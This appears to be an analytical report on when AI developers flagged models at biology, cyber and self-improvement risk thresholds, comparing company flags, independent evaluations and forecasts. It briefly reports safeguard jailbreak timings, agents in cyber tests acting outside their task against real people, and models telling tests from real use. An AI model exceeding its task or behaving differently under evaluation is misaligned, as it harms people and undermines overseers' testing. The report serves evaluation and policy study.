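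If Anthropic had kept its old threshold for AI research and flagged any model it could not confidently place below it, it would probably have flagged one in early 2026. That is about when OpenAI first flagged a model for cyber, and nine months before OpenAI flagged one for self-improvement. No other revision could have changed the order so much. The absence of a flag at Anthropic after February is therefore weak evidence about how far AI research automation had come, though the timing doesn't show that Anthropic rewrote the policy to avoid one.

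Version 3.1, in April, made clear that Anthropic meant a doubling of overall progress in AI capabilities, not of researchers' productivity. Anthropic considered this a clarification that did not significantly change the substance. But the difference is large for anyone who had read the earlier text as referring to productivity, because under the square-root assumption, doubling productivity would speed up progress by only about 40%.

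Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in Version 3.3 on May 26, 2026, saying the change was meant to match the threat better. Fourteen days later it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it judged to be below the new threshold. As with Google's withdrawn biology alert, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the models would have been below the old threshold.

Some of these threshold changes are deliberate. Since March 2025, Anthropic has committed to reconsidering its thresholds whenever it adopts a new set of required safeguards, so a flag can lead to a change in the next threshold. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework, so a later High or Critical rating may not mean what it does in the table of flags.

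### Separate thresholds or a common scale

Developers have good reason to define each threshold separately, because they use thresholds to choose safeguards. A single scale of danger would not show, for example, that a model able to break out of its own test environment requires monitoring inside the company, while one that can only advise a novice does not.

The alternatives are also hard to use. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers could set thresholds by the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure, but more computing power does not always bring more risk. They could instead limit the risk itself, which would make the domains comparable, but nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a future attack. Google's "expected harm at severe scale" is a step towards such a limit. It puts biology and cyber in the same terms, but its definition supports opposite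 conclusions about the same models.

The objection is that, because the thresholds are separate, the order of flags only records when each company's rules required it to act. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that subjective words such as "significant" may make organisations difficult to compare. Comparing two domains within one company is even harder because their definitions don't share even that word. Changing whom a model must help to meet the threshold, or how much doubt is enough to flag it, can add several months to biology's lead or remove its first flag.

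Biology's first place depends heavily on where thresholds were set, because it rests on precautionary flags and on a threshold about novices. The rest of the order depends less on this. Cyber comes first among OpenAI's confirmed flags, at the upper level, and probably under Google's definitions as Google applies them. None of the three companies' definitions puts AI research first, although Anthropic's old threshold could have put it level with cyber. Whenever developers revise a threshold, they could make future comparisons much easier by assessing their newest model against both the old and new definitions.

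## Where developers and independent evaluators agreed on timing and where they differed

Independent evaluators also found that models reached expert scores in biology before cyber. The fullest public record is the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. The report is dated December 18, 2025 (UK government factsheet, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

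### Two comparisons across domains

AISI found that models first outscored biologists with PhDs on open-ended questions at the start of 2024. A model first beat experts at troubleshooting experiments in mid-2024. By late 2024, models could write feasible laboratory protocols, some of which AISI checked in a laboratory. In mid-2025, models overtook experts at troubleshooting from photographs.

Models neared danger thresholds in cyber later. In late 2023, they completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks. By 2025, the best completed about half of them, and a model had completed an expert-level task for the first time.

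These dates put biology at least a year ahead, and a common standard would widen the gap. To reach the biology milestone, a model had to beat the experts' average score, while for cyber it had to succeed at only one expert-level task. Models from 2022 answered roughly 23% of the biology questions correctly, about 40% below the biologists' average of 38%, so by the cyber standard they had already reached the biology milestone.

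However, the biology tests mostly asked for written answers, while the cyber tests asked models to carry out tasks. On practical tasks, neither domain was clearly ahead. In biology, AISI also asked models to design a plasmid (a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering), and they could find the right sequences but struggled to put them together in the right order. In cyber, models increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages of a simulated network attack but seldom the other two.

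AISI also studied people without a scientific background. Those who used a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the model group would have. AISI added that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more succeeded more often.

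AISI's laboratory finding seems more worrying than the 2025 trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices with models were no more likely to finish the core tasks, but AISI gave no laboratory results for an internet-only group, and people who consult a model more often may simply be trying harder. The protocol result is stronger evidence, though it covers only writing a plan, not carrying it out.

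The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of published research led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, does not rank the domains, but its evidence supports two different orders. Models were far advanced in biology when tested against experts. Cyber was ahead in real-world use, because criminals and state-backed attackers were already using AI, and in one intrusion a model had done 80–90% of the work. The review found that in experiments AI could change beliefs as effectively as human writing, but that AI manipulation was not yet widespread. It judged that current systems lacked the abilities to escape human control.

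According to *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critical essay, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5.5 in both biology and cyber. OpenAI had already flagged earlier models as High in both domains, so these tests cannot show which threshold models reached first.

### When outsiders warned and when developers acted

The table compares early public results or warnings from outsiders with the developers' first flags. The outside evidence varies in strength, and in most cases the outsiders did not say that a model had reached a developer's threshold.

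| Domain | Early outside result or warning | First flag |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | By May 2025, models had outscored most experts on SecureBio's virology test | May 22, 2025 (Anthropic); July 17, 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Cyber, High | December 18, 2025: AISI reported the first success on expert-level tasks | February 5, 2026 (OpenAI) |
| Cyber, Critical | July 2026: safety experts thought OpenAI's models might be at Critical | August 7, 2026, as a precaution; confirmed September 1 |
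| Persuasion | March 2024: an experiment found GPT-4 more persuasive than people in debates when it had personal facts about its opponents, and not significantly different without them | None |
| Autonomous replication | December 2025: AISI reported a steep rise in test scores | None |
| AI research automation | No outside finding that a model had reached High | November 17, 2026 (OpenAI) |

In biology, public warnings and flags came close together, but AISI's tests suggest that models had the underlying knowledge more than a year earlier. The companies may have known this, because until December 2025 AISI shared its results mainly with governments and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI's dates are approximate because they refer to a model's first release, and it sometimes tested a later version. Some abilities dated to 2024 may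 therefore be more recent than they appear.

AISI's attacks on safeguards provide separate evidence that developers prioritized biology. Its experts needed ten minutes to get one model to answer harmful biology requests reliably, but more than seven hours for another model released six months later. Safeguards in other areas were usually much easier to get past.

In cyber, AISI published its report on the same day that OpenAI judged GPT-5.2-Codex to be below High, seven weeks before OpenAI first rated a model High. AISI did not name the model that had completed expert-level tasks, and completing one such task would not have met OpenAI's definition of High. Irregular's December results for GPT-5.2-Codex are better evidence that OpenAI's first High rating came late.

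In July, OpenAI was slower than its critics to use the Critical label. But it was more willing to use the label than Irregular's results required, since Irregular counted none of Astra's targets as fully hardened. The critics had not tested the models, and the two groups were judging different models, so both could have been right.

Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview had better outside support. AISI's tests and Epoch AI's review both found a real jump in hacking ability, although Epoch AI was unsure how much better the model was at finding flaws.

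For persuasion, outside results gave developers little reason to warn of danger. In an AISI experiment, people who researched political issues with a chatbot gained about as much accurate knowledge as those who searched the internet, and both groups came to believe less misinformation. This suggests that ordinary use had not become a severe danger, but it does not rule out deliberate manipulation, since the chatbots were there to inform people.

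### The review of Claude Mythos 5.1

In September 2026, a group of outside researchers reviewed Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, the company's upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if it could replace the very rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to design and use a new weapon. Anthropic already treated the model as having reached the lower threshold, which covers help with known weapons.

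Anthropic relied mainly on experts who questioned the model and judged its work. They generally found it similar to Mythos 5, able to do most steps but with some gaps. Some rated it a knowledgeable specialist, but none considered it a world-leading expert. Anthropic concluded that the model still made too many mistakes that were hard to catch.

The test scores also suggested a small improvement over the best earlier Claude results. They rose from 42% to 46% on protein design and from 47.7% to 49.3% on a hard set of protein predictions, but fell from 80% to 77% on understanding laboratory protocols.

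The reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 was probably below CB-2, but thought Anthropic's evidence was too thin for a decision of this importance. The expert tests may have involved fewer than ten people, and only three assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. If 60% of qualified experts would have put the model over the threshold, there would still be about a 6% chance (0.4³ = 0.064) that three chosen at random would all put it below. Experts who know they are judging the same model may also influence each other, which would make a small panel even less informative.

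The reviewers also questioned a test in which the model had to analyse and design RNA sequences. People had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics chip and one million tokens, which would cost about $50 at Anthropic's prices. The reviewers valued a specialist's time at $150 to $250 an hour and estimated that people had received two to ten times the model's resources, although the prices alone would imply six to 15 times.

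Equal spending is not quite the right standard, because CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team that could spend thousands of dollars on one design. The reviewers' request for scores at larger budgets is more useful, because it would show whether the score kept rising past the limit of one million tokens. If it did, Anthropic would have measured only part of what the model could do.

The strongest criticism was that Anthropic had given outsiders a nearly final version of the model to test for autonomy risks but disclosed no similar check for chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio had reviewed one of the company's recent Risk Reports, and the reviewers wanted comparable access for each major model release. They also noted that Anthropic appeared to have added no new automated test for CB-2 since May 28, 2026. Expert panels take time, so Anthropic may struggle to rely on them if models improve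 faster.

Anthropic's safeguards partly address this criticism. The company was not fully confident in its judgment that the model was below the threshold and applied strong protections for biology anyway, which reduces the danger if that judgment was wrong. But the public version, Fable 5.1, did worse than Fable 5 in longer test conversations about biological weapons. The rate of safe responses fell from 94% to 73% through the interface for software developers and from 92% to 89% in the Claude app. The safeguards also do not show whether the model had reached the threshold. An outside assessor with access to the unpublished evidence could have helped to check that.

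### How independent the agreement is

The reviewers reached the same conclusion as Anthropic, using evidence that Anthropic had chosen to publish. Their agreement shows that the published reasoning was plausible, but it is not an independent measurement of the model.

The same problem affects broader reviews. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites Anthropic's planning trial of Claude Opus 4 as evidence that AI could substantially help people plan a biological attack, so treating the report and Anthropic's flag as separate findings would count the same trial twice. The report also covers only evidence published before December 2025, so it could not consider the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Developers and outside evaluators also share tests, such as SecureBio's virology questions, and any weakness in a shared test affects both sets of results.

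An evaluator with its own tests still depends on the developer for access to the model. AISI often cannot fine-tune a model and does not always build software to improve its performance, so it may underestimate what a determined attacker could do with the model. When AISI improved the supporting software for one model, the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. Models can also sometimes tell a test from real use, which makes a low score less reassuring whether the developer or an independent evaluator runs the test.

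A developer or government can also withdraw an evaluator's access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days, but that delay matters when a company can go from its first warning to a public release in 27 days, as OpenAI did with Astra.

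AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after AI agents went outside their assigned task and acted against real people, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It reported the incident in August and was ready to resume most testing around October 1. The pause probably overlapped with OpenAI's decision that Astra was at Critical, when a second opinion on cyber would have been especially valuable.

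The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that no outsider tested GPT-5.5 for self-improvement. It argues that independent bodies should decide when a model has crossed a threshold, and proposes a halt once METR's 50% time horizon passes two months. A fixed number would be harder for a company to reinterpret, but an independent body would still need to use judgement because METR has struggled to measure even much shorter horizons precisely.

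AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for independent evaluators to work inside every leading AI company. Under the letter's conditions, evaluators would control what they write and have the same access as the company's senior risk staff. The company could not own them, give them other significant business or make their pay depend on their findings. It could remove sensitive details from their reports, but only for limited reasons and within a set time.

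Staff at METR and SecureBio were among the signatories. They stand to benefit from better terms for evaluators, but they also know from experience how the current terms limit their work. The letter mentions both organisations as early adopters of a standard for such terms.

In September 2026, several companies promised evaluators access like that of their own employees. Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that this may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or companies ignore their findings. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that risks now emerge earlier, while a company is still developing a model. An evaluator who arrives shortly before release can confirm that the model has a dangerous ability, but may be unable to tell when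 it first appeared.

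## What the intervals so far say about later thresholds

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology on July 17, 2025, in cyber on February 5, 2026, and in AI self-improvement on November 17, 2026. The first gap was 203 days and the second was 285. A forecast made in February 2026 by repeating the first gap would have put the self-improvement date at August 27, 2026, 82 days too early.

Two gaps are very little to extrapolate from, and the dates make them look more precise than they are. If OpenAI's judgements were right, its models crossed each threshold sometime between the last model it judged to be below the threshold and the first it treated as having reached it.

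| Threshold | Last model below | First model treated as High |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | o3, April 16, 2025 | ChatGPT agent, July 17, 2025 |
| Cyber | GPT-5.2-Codex, December 18, 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 5, 2026 |
| AI self-improvement | GPT-6 Astra, September 3, 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 17, 2026 |

On these dates, the first interval was between 154 and 295 days and the second between 210 and 334. The second was probably longer, but perhaps not by much. The ranges overlap, and if each crossing was equally likely to have happened on any day in its window, there is about a 15% chance that the second interval was shorter.

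OpenAI also placed GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol below High in self-improvement, but neither model narrows the second range, because GPT-5.6 Sol came out before GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol came out on the same day as the model OpenAI flagged.

Both ends of the biology window are also doubtful. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High but not o3, although GPT-5 was barely better. If o3 was already at the threshold, the first interval could be longer than 295 days. The biology and cyber flags were precautions, so the models may have crossed those thresholds after the flags, and in biology perhaps not at all.

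Unreleased models may have crossed the thresholds earlier. This would affect the dates more than the intervals, because a constant delay between an internal model and its release would shift every date by the same amount. The intervals would be wrong only if the delay had changed. For example, if OpenAI had its first self-improvement model for three months before release but its first cyber model for only one, the second interval would be about two months too long.

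### Adding the Critical flag

Whether the intervals are steadily shrinking depends on which flags are counted. Counting the confirmed Critical flag in cyber (September 1, 2026), the gaps between OpenAI's flags are 203, 208 and 77 days. Counting the precautionary warning of August 7 instead, they are 203, 183 and 102 days. This second sequence is only weak evidence of acceleration, because three unequal gaps in random order would shrink steadily one time in six.

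The step from High to Critical in cyber took 208 days. The same interval would put self-improvement at Critical on June 13, 2027. However, it would also have put biology at Critical on February 10, 2026, and OpenAI still had not flagged a model at that level in biology when it released GPT-6.2 nine months later.

### How the forecasts of 2025 fared

Forecasters on the website Metaculus tried to predict these dates directly. *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved* (2025) covers each of OpenAI's tracked categories. Dozens of forecasters answered the self-improvement question, but only one answered each of the biology and cyber questions.

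| Threshold | Forecast | Forecasters | OpenAI's first flag | Days too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | April 14, 2026 | 1 | July 17, 2025 | 271 |
| Cyber, High | April 20, 2026 | 1 | February 5, 2026 | 74 |
| Cyber, Critical | April 23, 2027 | 1 | September 1, 2026 | 234 |
| Self-improvement, High | December 16, 2028 | 45 | November 17, 2026 | 760 |
| Biology, Critical | August 16, 2027 | 1 | None | |
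| Self-improvement, Critical | September 2031 | 45 | None | |

All four forecasts that can be checked were too late. Three were single forecasts that may come from the same person, so they are not independent evidence of a general bias. The error on self-improvement is stronger evidence because that forecast came from a group. In October 2025 the group expected to wait about 38 months for High, and the wait was 13 months. A Metaculus estimate from 42 forecasters, made slightly before the group's, put High even later, in April 2029, and Critical in October 2032.

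The group of 45 forecast that models would reach Critical about 33 months after High. Counting from when High was actually flagged, that would be August 2029. If the group overestimated this gap by the same factor as the wait for High, Critical would come after about 11 months, in October 2027. The forecasts don't show which correction is better, since people who misjudged when AI could serve as an engineer's assistant may still be right about when it could be a fully automated researcher.

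Traders on a play-money market did somewhat better. In 2025, Manifold's *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level* gave a 31% chance that OpenAI would report High in self-improvement before 2027. At those odds the flag was not a great surprise, although the estimate was based on very little trading.

Another market, *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first*, used OpenAI's 2023 definitions. In mid-2025 its traders gave AI research the highest chance of coming first, at 23%, followed by persuasion at 19% and helping a student make a known weapon at 17%. They gave 4% to a model that could carry out a detailed plan for hacking a well-protected target. AI research came last of OpenAI's three High flags, and persuasion no longer had a threshold. The definitions had changed by then, but the traders seem to have underestimated hacking.

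A policy change can also remove the threshold that a forecast is about. In Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached* (2025), two forecasters expected Anthropic's lower AI research threshold to be reached in August 2027 and the upper one in February 2028. Anthropic replaced both thresholds in February 2026.

The most accurate forecasts came from OpenAI, shortly before each event. It published its plans for High in biology 29 days before it flagged a model at that level. When it placed GPT-5.2-Codex below High in cyber, it expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future", and it flagged one 49 days later. It warned about Critical in cyber 25 days before the confirmation. The forecasts were accurate because OpenAI could see its own unreleased models, but such warnings give outsiders only weeks to prepare.

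### Task length and general ability

METR's 50% time horizon can also be used to extrapolate, without relying on the flags. The horizon was about a working week for GPT-6 Astra and has recently doubled every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months over the longer run. OpenAI does not define its Critical threshold for self-improvement by task length, so estimating a date requires assuming how long a horizon a fully automated researcher would need. The table counts from Astra's release and treats a year of work as 50 weeks.

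| Horizon assumed necessary | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months of work | 3.1 | August 2027 | June 2028 |
| One year of work | 5.6 | May 2028 | December 2029 |

At the faster rate, raising the standard from two months of work to a year delays the projected date by only about nine months. The date depends as much on the doubling rate as on the standard. These dates may still be too early, because a model that fails half its year-long projects is not obviously better than human research scientists, and the tasks METR uses are tidier than real research.

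They may also be too late. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect the time horizon eventually to grow faster than exponentially. A model that can plan and correct errors well enough for tasks of several weeks should need few new skills for tasks of several months.

General indices of ability combine many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models.

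An acceleration can be a one-time increase in speed or the start of continuing increases. In late 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued for one-time increases in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread. OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI agents were making research ever faster, OpenAI should have sped up a second time, but nostalgebraist saw only one doubling at each company. Anthropic's acceleration might therefore have come from the same change in training methods, made a year later.

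If that is right, scores should keep rising at about their present speed, and models should reach thresholds steadily but not at an increasing pace. However, an index is a poor guide to any one domain. GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at hacking, for example, but no better on the viral-shell test for the Critical threshold in biology.

### The fall in pretraining loss

The strongest evidence for a recent acceleration comes from data OpenAI published in November 2026. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before reinforcement learning. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure. For each token in a piece of text, researchers look up the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average over all *N* tokens:

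*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*

OpenAI reported how well 13 models since GPT-3.5 predicted a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. It measured this by loss, which is lower when predictions are better.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these data for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.156 means the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token rises by about 17% (e^0.156 ≈ 1.17), compared with about 2% a year on the earlier trend. At the new rate, the loss falls as much in nine months as it would have in more than five years at the old one. The fit leaves out another unreleased model.

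A sevenfold change in loss does not mean dangerous abilities will arrive seven times as fast. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI raised its first High flag in biology during that period, so a forecaster watching only loss would have missed it.

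Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He considers loss excellent for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds.

The size of the break is also disputed. Mowshowitz reports a worry that OpenAI did not correct for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how its models divide text into tokens. If the newer tokens are longer and harder to predict, the uncorrected loss would understate progress before 2026 and exaggerate the later fall. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small.

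gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, accepts the fall but explains it as catching up. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026, applied two years of ordinary research at once and used computing power that had become available in the meantime. METR's baseline would then be unusually low, because it includes the lost years. Spread over the whole period since GPT-3.5, the loss fell by roughly 0.05 a year. If gw is right, progress should eventually drop back to something like that rate, about a third of the recent one but still twice the old trend.

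Broader measures have not shown the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation, given on December 5, that models differ in how well they use additional output. If so, a model that gains a lot from reasoning at length could make up for weaker pretraining, and a capability index would rise more smoothly than the loss falls.

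The data give good reason to expect further progress but are a weak basis for predicting when it will come. They are more relevant to self-improvement than to biology because the sample consists of OpenAI's own code. Viral-shell scores were flat months after the loss had begun to fall faster.

### Why later intervals might shrink or grow

An interval depends on how much harder the next threshold is as well as on how fast models improve. If *D* is the distance in ability between two thresholds and *v* is the speed of progress, the interval is

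*T* = *D*/*v*

OpenAI's second interval was 1.4 times as long as its first. If progress was twice as fast during the second, the distance must have been about 2.8 times as great. Nobody can measure this distance across domains, so a longer interval doesn't rule out faster progress.

The best argument for shorter intervals is that AI now helps to produce the next AI. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, describes this loop in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). More capable models do more research work, which increases the total research effort and leads to still more capable models. In response to METR's study of Anthropic, Davidson concluded that full automation of AI research was closer, and approaching faster, than he had thought.

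Davidson's argument depends on whether extra work still helps when the supply of chips stays the same. He thinks additional AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without hitting a shortage of computing power, which counts against the most pessimistic economic models. But a shortage could still appear later, and some better algorithms may emerge only at larger scales of training. He therefore considers runaway acceleration more likely than before but far from inevitable.

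Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents did less work than people in OpenAI's research organisation in June 2026, but 3.1 times as much by mid-August. Lorica adds that OpenAI's chief scientist expects AI could help bring a burst of better training algorithms as early as 2027. Such a burst could shorten the intervals in every domain, including those with little recent progress.

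The same OpenAI figures also give reasons for caution. Agents rarely did high-level planning, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed a human to step in at least once. As agents take over the easy work, researchers will spend more of their time on the work agents cannot do. Part of the recent progress may also have come from spending much more on reinforcement learning. A company can multiply that spending quickly while it is a small share of the total, but once the share is large, the spending can grow only about as fast as the company's supply of chips.

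Safeguards may also lengthen the intervals. After OpenAI's August warning, the number of processors it allocated to Astra-class models fell by about 59% in a week. But its allocation to other models rose by about 17%, which offset most of the fall, according to Help Net Security. Restricting one model can therefore delay the next threshold in that model's strongest domain without slowing the company's research overall.

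### Critical in self-improvement and in biology

Most of these methods put Critical in self-improvement between mid-2027 and the end of 2029. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is within that range and 16 months after the High flag. It also reports that OpenAI met its earlier goal of a "research intern" on time by its own measures. The automated researcher would choose its own questions and run experiments with less human help. The Critical definition requires more than that, so OpenAI could meet its target without reaching Critical.

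A precautionary flag could come earlier than any of these dates. Anyone planning around this threshold should probably allow for it being reached in 2027, because every forecast that can be checked gave a date that was too late. But a confident prediction of 2027 would mostly assume that the pace of the last few months continues.

The methods are much less useful for predicting when models will reach Critical in biology. On the test of how well bat coronaviruses enter other mammals' cells, OpenAI's models gained 0.02 between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra and needed another 0.30. Fifteen more gains of that size, at a little over two months each, would take about three years. The viral-shell scores are flat, so extrapolating them gives no date. Mowshowitz found only small net progress on the Critical-level tests in GPT-6.2. He doubted that the new models deserved a Critical rating in biology,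 but he was not confident about this.

Scores like these can jump if a company starts training its models for biological design, and OpenAI may also change its preliminary thresholds. The definition's second route, in which a model does all the production itself, depends less on original ideas than on working reliably for weeks, which is the ability that has improved fastest. GPT-6.2's simulated laboratory project was an early step toward this, although in a real laboratory equipment can fail and somebody has to supply the materials. A model might therefore reach Critical in biology through automation when, judging by the design tests, that still seems years away.
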